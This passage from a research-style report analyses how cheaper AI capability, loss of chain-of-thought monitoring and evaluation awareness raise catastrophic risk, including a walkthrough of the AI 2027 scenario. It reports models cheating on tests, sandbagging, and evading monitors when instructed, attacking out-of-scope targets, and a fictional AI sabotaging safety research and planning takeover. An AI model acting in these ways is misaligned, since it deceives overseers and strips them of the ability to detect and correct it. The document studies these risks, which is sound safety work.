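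More attackers make it more likely that at least one succeeds. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% with 10 attackers, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. But defenders can buy cheap AI too. If they used it to reduce each attacker's chance to 0.01%, 100 attackers would pose no more danger than 10 did before. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their leading models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where the attacker may have a large advantage even against a defender with a better model.

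Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ widely. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for the whole market, adjusted for model quality.

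| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest model at a given level of performance | From April 2023 | 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark run | Models offering the best value at the time | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, per task | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | From 2023 | About 13-fold |
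| Zhu, per token | List prices across the market, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
| Zhu, per task | The same, multiplied by the tokens each model uses | Parts of April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

Part of the difference comes from whether an estimate measures the price per token or the price per task. If a model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 100,000 tokens for a job, the job costs $1. If a newer model costs $2 per million tokens but reasons at greater length and needs a million tokens, the job costs $2. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the price of the job has doubled. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's per-token figures. Zhu could not settle the question because the token counts all came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and withdrew a per-task result from an earlier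 version of the paper. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate, too few to test that estimate.

The estimates also track different prices. Zhu's index covers everything on sale, but an attacker needs only the cheapest model that can do the job, so the estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues are better guides to misuse. Prices may also fall faster for newer abilities than for older ones. On a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

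Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This cost can rise while prices fall because people use the newest models for harder work, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that harder tasks often need more steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on the longest tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate, they cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and that this share has not risen. An attacker may therefore pay more than last year for the newest ability, even though the ability available last year now costs much less.

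Attackers who rent a model face a barrier besides price, because the company can refuse or ban them. Nobody can do this once an open-weight model is on an attacker's own computer, and Pilz and colleagues call releasing a model's weights irreversible. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that put open-weight models between a few months and a year behind the best closed ones. By November 2025, most of the best-value low- and mid-priced models on the science test were open-weight, while closed models had the best scores. These comparisons use general benchmarks, and the lag in a dangerous skill such as hacking could be shorter or longer.

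### Rules that rely on scarce computing power

Some rules use computing power as a proxy for danger, because a regulator can estimate the size of a training run more easily than it can test for every harmful ability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, originally presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, an equally dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

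How soon this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that imply from one year to nearly six. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Estimate of progress | Annual gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the computing power is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
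| Pretraining, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Pretraining, all sizes | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 1 year |

This route depends on small developers benefiting from better algorithms. If most improvements work only with enormous computing power, a group below the threshold gains much less from them. Cunningham and colleagues caution that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies were paying for large runs. In that case, researchers with little computing power might find methods suited to small runs.

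A regulator can lower the threshold, though this brings more harmless models under the rules, or test for dangerous abilities directly. Even a fixed threshold would cover the largest developers, who probably encounter new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing them could address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Such rules are of little use unless people spend that time preparing for smaller developers to catch up.

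Computing power also limits how many copies of a model someone can run, so an attacker who downloads a model for free still needs chips to run thousands of agents. This limit is also loosening. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only raw computing capacity would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents.

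### DeepSeek R1

A gain in capability can look cheaper than it was, as it did when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The $5.6 million that the Chinese company reported covered the final training run for V3, the model from which it then built R1, but not the earlier research and experiments, which can cost far more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and another estimate of similar proportions at Chinese companies. If the same proportion held for DeepSeek, the computing behind V3 would have cost something like $56 million, before salaries.

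Using R1 cost much less than producing it. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run and modify it without paying for the research. This suddenly changed who could have a reasoning model and at what price. R1 was not a leap in what AI could do, since OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, about four months earlier.

That change is visible in Zhu's index, which fell in steps as new models arrived. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both entered the index in February, so the effect of R1 alone is unclear. The index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

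R1 increased access, but it didn't remove the leaders' advantage or end the need for large budgets. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This fits the performance effect, because a company that learns to train models more cheaply can spend the savings on a better model.

No catastrophe followed R1's release, but this is weak evidence that such releases are safe. Even if R1 had doubled the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%, there would still have been a 99% chance of a year without one.

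### Rivals cutting safety work

A developer that expects a rival to catch up soon has less time for testing. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes three months. A company with a six-month lead can finish them and still release its model first. If a cheap training method reduces the lead to one month, the company must either cut the tests short or let its rival go first. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead, so if a cheap method eliminated its lead, it might not pause even if its staff were just as worried about the model.

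This route requires a developer to value being first more than the safety work it gives up. Pilz and colleagues give reasons why it might. When AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, a small performance advantage can bring very large rewards. An early leader may also keep its customers through network effects and economies of scale after others have matched its model.

But cheap imitation can weaken the motive to race. If a rival can reproduce a $1 billion model for $10 million a month later, investors have less reason to pay for the original. A cheap gain also wouldn't lead developers to skip testing if rules bound all of them, or if the leader accepted delay, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't infer much from that example about what OpenAI would do with a rival only weeks behind. The data on price and efficiency don't measure how much testing developers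 skip under pressure, so this route has less numerical support than the others.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Automated AI research is a precursor to other dangerous abilities because a model that is good at it could bring all of them forward. OpenAI has a capability threshold for it, and it drives the plot of the scenario *AI 2027*. The worry is that better AI produces better algorithms, which produce still better AI, until progress accelerates without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it requires that

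(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To sustain the loop, those seven points must make research productive enough to triple efficiency again, which requires productivity to rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

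Reported gains have been smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Its models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and even that estimate gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, below the required 1.

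A loop of that strength would still speed up progress. Each improvement would lead to a further improvement 0.56 times as large, then another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. In the model, with training compute constant, algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without the loop. Safeguards could fail to keep up with that pace even without runaway progress.

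The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Independent assessments are less impressive. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research, but that AI would claim that it could. The next month, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

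Even a loop that passed the threshold could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process needs almost no computing power, the total has fallen by almost half, and further improvements to the process can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and suggest that shortages of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could end them.

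In a paper published six weeks later, Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration more plausible. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while capability gains alone spread a fixed supply of computing power over more and more tasks. He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations.

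The two papers disagree less than they appear to. The 9% figure describes how much AI has helped researchers so far, while Tadepalli asks what would happen in the long run if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues consider among the best reasons to doubt an acceleration, so his 49% is not the probability of one in the real world.

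Tadepalli's simulations show how much an analyst could learn from a cheap capability gain. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Learning that progress was in the fastest fifth would raise the model's estimated probability of an acceleration from 49% to 85%, a relative risk of about 1.7 for the acceleration, not for a catastrophe. A single price cut would be much weaker evidence, because prices also fall for reasons that don't make a fixed stock of chips do more research. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold annual fall in prices to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition.

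An acceleration would bring a catastrophe closer mainly by leaving less time to develop safeguards, and it might not affect every danger equally. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in AI's abilities as a whole. Finding software flaws seems to be one of these areas, because a computer can quickly check whether an exploit works, while each test in growing a pathogen takes a laboratory and time. A narrow acceleration could therefore make hacking much more dangerous well before it made biological weapons much more dangerous.

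## How does losing the ability to monitor AI systems raise the risk?

When monitoring is lost, the people responsible for AI systems know less about the work those systems are doing. Unlike a cheap capability gain, this doesn't change what the systems can do or who can use them.

Much of what people know about a model's activity comes from its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Observers, often other AI models, search this text for signs of misbehaviour, but they can't if the model stops writing its reasoning down or writes it in a form nobody can follow. People predict a model's future behaviour largely from tests, which are informative only if the model would act the same way outside them. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Testers also estimate a model's abilities,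 but if it solves nearly every task they have, they can't tell how much more it could do.

### Detection as a barrier and as evidence

Take an invented AI system with a 10% chance of seriously misbehaving in a given year. If somebody detects the misbehaviour, they stop it in time. If nobody does, it causes serious harm in 20% of cases. With a detection rate of d, the yearly probability of harm is

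P(harm) = 10% × (1 − d) × 20%.

The risk is 0.2% if monitoring detects 90% of misbehaviour and 1% if it detects only 50%. Weaker monitoring therefore makes the risk five times as high, even though the system's behaviour is the same. Monitoring acts here as a barrier, a safeguard that must fail before a harmful sequence can continue.

Monitoring also provides evidence about whether a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A clean record is less reassuring when the check behind it misses more misaligned systems. Suppose a developer estimates that a new system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and has a check that never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned. If the check catches 90% of those, 10 of the 910 systems with clean records are misaligned, or 1.1%. If it catches 50%, 50 of the 950 systems with clean records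 are misaligned, or 5.3%.

| Detection rate | Yearly probability of serious harm | Chance that a system with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 2% | 10% |

Harm depends on the share of misbehaviour that monitoring misses, so a small decline in a very good monitor can raise the risk a lot. If detection falls from 90% to 80%, the share missed rises from 10% to 20%, which doubles the risk.

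The weaker evidence affects later decisions, such as whether to release the system or let it help train its successor. A developer that accepts at most a 2% chance of misalignment would approve the system after a clean result from the 90% check but reject it after a clean result from the 50% check. An unnoticed loss of monitoring is therefore worse than a known one, because a developer unaware that detection had fallen to 50% would still believe the chance was 1.1% and approve the system.

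### Reading a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its argument starts with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information passes through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. To carry a result from a later layer back to an earlier one, the model has to write it down and read it in again, much as a person doing long multiplication needs paper. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning. Models learn from human text, so they usually write this reasoning in language people can understand.

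On easier tasks, models often think aloud without needing to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable than thinking aloud out of necessity. Monitoring has had considerable success so far, since models that cheated or sabotaged a task often stated their intention outright, but the researchers could not say how much of that success was due to habit and how much to necessity.

They give four ways in which a model's reasoning could stop being readable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because a correct answer earns the reward however the model reached it. Developers might grade the reasoning itself, and so teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Grading only the final answers can have a weaker version of this effect, because the same parts of the model may produce both the answers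 and the reasoning. New designs could also let a model reason at length without putting its reasoning into words.

Researchers have developed ways to measure how well AI systems can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests more directly whether a monitor reaches the right conclusion. Once Astra has finished a task, OpenAI shows a record of the work to another model, which acts as the monitor and has to judge, for example, whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answers with the known facts. The score counts both the cases the monitor correctly flags and those it correctly clears, so a monitor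 can't do well by flagging everything.

Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor saw only the reasoning or both the reasoning and the actions, but higher when the monitor saw only the actions. Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes none. The gap mostly closed where Astra reasoned at greater length, except in two test environments. The higher scores for actions are also less encouraging than they look, because in one environment Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

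OpenAI also measures how well a model can follow instructions to change how it writes its reasoning. A model that can do this on request might also be able to do it to mislead a monitor. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16%, and GPT-5.5 less than 2%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that monitorability had decreased. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests with such instructions, so they are stronger evidence that Astra can evade monitoring than that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide long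 reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

However, OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold. The argument from necessity still holds for sufficiently difficult tasks, but it applies to fewer tasks than before.

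OpenAI has not established why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause it. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which can reuse the same layers before producing a token. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. If OpenAI is right about the architecture, monitorability can decline substantially without architectural changes. The trend had continued by November. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the newer model as better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

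### Trusting behaviour in tests

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, September 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

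OpenAI warned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, which could explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it. If o3 still acted covertly at the old rate in tests it didn't recognise, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests, and behave well in all of those, to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. But recognising far fewer tests could still have made the training look more effective than it was.

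The difficulty was more obvious a year later, when Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six simulated environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate more than 99% lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. However, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples across the evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

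OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by making its tests resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records and had each model continue them in a simulation. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model expressed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it excludes only the awareness that the models wrote down. A model that stopped mentioning its suspicions would lower the measured rate of evaluation awareness even if it recognised just as many tests, so losing readable reasoning makes this problem harder to detect.

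Repeating a test doesn't necessarily help. If the earlier check that catches 50% of misaligned systems has an independent 50% chance of catching one each time it is run, four clean results reduce the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.7%. But the 50% could instead mean that half of misaligned systems never recognise the test and always fail, while the other half always recognise it and pass. In that case, the first clean result reduces the chance of misalignment to 5.3%, and further clean results don't reduce it any more.

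Bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that its environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. AISI could not yet say how far this explained the attacks. It also noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated.

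Fewer visible faults can be a reason for concern. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An analyst who sees such an improvement has to compare how likely it would be if the model were well behaved with how likely it would be if the model were only harder to catch.

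### Measuring what a model can do

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it, then has the model try the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t, which one can write as

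P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The estimate is good only if the tests include enough tasks that the model fails. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 94% of one-hour tasks and a model with a 64-hour horizon completes 98%, so a tester could easily mistake one for the other. On 32-hour tasks, the difference is obvious because the two models succeed 33% and 67% of the time. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

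The uncertainty was already large for models below that limit. METR (2026) said in January that it did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted an even wider range for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of statistical method also mattered more as hard tasks ran out. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

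For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had to decide what to do when the model exploited faults in a test or broke its rules. It published three estimates:

| Model and treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
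| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four to seven months, that gap is roughly 18 to 32 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied those scores, and a trend helps little in spotting a model that departs from it.

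METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one new task models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Computers can't mark such work, so testing it takes more expert time. The 16-hour warning applied to the older set of tasks, and testers can recover some of their lost ability to measure AI systems if they keep making harder ones.

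Poor measurement can exaggerate a model's abilities as well as understate them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. The results also suggest that high scores can mislead.

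Uncertainty about a model's capabilities raises the risk because a developer may underestimate them, and the model may then pass a capability threshold without the safeguards that the threshold is supposed to trigger. Deliberate underperformance by models would make such underestimates more common. Overestimates may instead lead the developer to waste money on safeguards it doesn't need.

### Missing feedback as a cause of accidents

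Safety engineers have a general explanation for why poor information leads to accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from industries such as aviation that treats a system as a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process, sensors report what the process is doing, and the controller chooses its next command based on its understanding of the process. An accident becomes possible when the system leaves its safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed. For example, an operator who trusts a pressure gauge that reads low will keep heating a boiler that is about to burst, even though the operator, the burner and the shut-off valve are all working properly.

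A developer that supervises a model is in a similar position. It can restrict the model or shut it down, and it relies on written reasoning, behavioural tests and capability measurements to decide when to do so. Even a perfectly reliable off switch is of little use without good information. In the invented example, the monitor prevented harm only when somebody acted on what it had detected.

Late information can be almost as bad as none, and METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, by which time a developer may already be using the model internally. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines control to include both monitoring and intervention. It also points out that major decisions about development and deployment depend on risk assessments, so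 one faulty measurement can affect many choices.

Barrett and colleagues analyze only a simple loop with one controller, leaving out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify themselves. They do not estimate how often missing feedback would lead to a catastrophe, so their account supports treating a loss of monitoring as a cause of risk but not assigning it a particular weight.

### How much protection would remain

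Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that readable reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's thinking, and warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought can create a false sense of security. How much risk its loss adds depends on how much misbehaviour it revealed that other monitoring would have missed. In the invented example, if monitoring actions alone caught 85% of misbehaviour and adding the reasoning raised this to 90%, losing the reasoning would increase the risk from 0.2% to 0.3%, not to 1%.

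Other checks are one layer of protection among several, and they make up for unreadable reasoning only to the extent that they catch what it would have revealed. For some dangers they may catch enough. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are suspicious enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect. If a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions may look the same whether it failed honestly or on purpose. OpenAI is also investigating methods that encourage a model to confess, and monitors that examine its internal activity. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cautions that interpretability methods like these monitors still need research breakthroughs before they can be relied on to oversee AI agents.

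OpenAI released Astra despite the decline mainly because the model misbehaved less. In the coding simulation, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lower rate of misbehaviour can compensate for worse detection, but only if it falls a long way. If detection in the invented example drops from 90% to 50%, halving the rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 5% still leaves a risk of 0.5%. The rate would have to fall to 2% to bring the risk back to 0.2%.

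The flags also depend on monitoring, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation from the models' reasoning. Suppose its monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour, or 73 of about 81 cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often, its flag count would mean that the monitor caught only 42% of its cases. Astra probably improved in some respects, because it also did better in tests that OpenAI judged by the models' actions. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But AISI's exercises gave the opposite result, so the improvement may not extend to every setting.

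Keeping a model's reasoning readable could have drawbacks. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that training the reasoning directly would make the model behave substantially better, and they don't recommend preserving monitorability regardless of the drawbacks. In the invented example, training that reduced misbehaviour from 10% to 2% would be worthwhile if detection fell from 90% but stayed above 50%. The developer would then have to confirm that misbehaviour had fallen to 2%, using a monitor that now missed up to half of it.

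## What part do intermediate developments play in narrative scenarios?

A narrative scenario describes a possible future as a chain of events, each helping to cause the next. It can connect developments that look separate on a list of risks. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI systems take over most AI research and help to invent a way of reasoning that people can't read, so a gain in capability makes AI reasoning harder to monitor.

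Scenario writers can show that an event matters without giving it a number. They can make the story branch at that event, with a different ending for each outcome. They can also rank possible developments by importance and uncertainty, then build several scenarios around those that rank high on both.

### How *AI 2027* came about

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it builds a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first finished the "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everyone, and then wrote a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control,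 from roughly the same starting point.

The group aimed for predictive accuracy but never thought this exact story was likely. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says they tried to give the most likely answer to the biggest questions, such as whether the AI systems would be misaligned, and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the systems develop. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the group's single most likely year for human-level AI, but its median estimates were somewhat later.

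Choosing the most likely event at every step would have distorted the story in a different way, by leaving out surprises. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely event will never include one of these, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in two years is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises.

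### From cheaper models to a vote

OpenBrain twice releases a model that costs a tenth as much as the one it is based on. The first, Agent-1-mini, comes out in late 2026 and helps convince the public that AI is important. The second, Agent-3-mini, comes out in July 2027 and is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Shortly before that release, outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

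The model's weights never leave OpenBrain's servers, where its safeguards hold. The cheap models therefore help cause economic disruption and public hostility in the story, but they don't cause the catastrophe. This doesn't show that cheap models are safe. The story would have gone very differently if a competitor had published the weights of a similar model, and nobody in it finds a cheap way to train one from scratch.

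The automation of AI research helps cause nearly everything that happens later in the scenario. The AI Futures Project measures it with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI than it would without it. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten months of normal progress in one month.

| Date in the story | Leading system | Progress multiplier |
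|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier rises more slowly than the supply of labour. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit the gain to a factor of four. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

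In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task within 2027. The group considered it plausible that this could happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, it would take about five years, and governments that have weeks to react in the scenario would have much longer.

China's theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 leaves even less room for delay. It keeps DeepCent, the fictional Chinese developer, close behind OpenBrain, so the United States could lose its lead during any pause.

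In the scenario, OpenBrain's automated researchers help develop "neuralese" in March 2027. A model that reasons in text passes its intermediate results back to itself as tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). Neuralese instead feeds the model's internal vectors of thousands of numbers straight back into its early layers. This could carry over 1,000 times as much information, but people can't read it. Researchers have to ask the model to translate its own thoughts or rely on tools that only partly work. By September, Agent-3 can't understand Agent-4's reasoning either, although its job is to supervise Agent-4.

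The loss of readable reasoning is a cause in the story. The AI Futures Project says that if the systems that automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be "much easier to notice" and the outlook more hopeful. In the notation used earlier, this means P(U|c) is higher than P(U|not c), though the group doesn't estimate by how much. The group thinks models could have much the same effect without neuralese, by reasoning in an artificial language or by learning to write English that looks harmless to a monitor.

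Evidence that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain appears in September 2027. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover, but the probes sometimes raise false alarms. The evidence is a sign of danger rather than a cause, since Agent-4 became misaligned during training and would be just as dangerous if nobody had looked.

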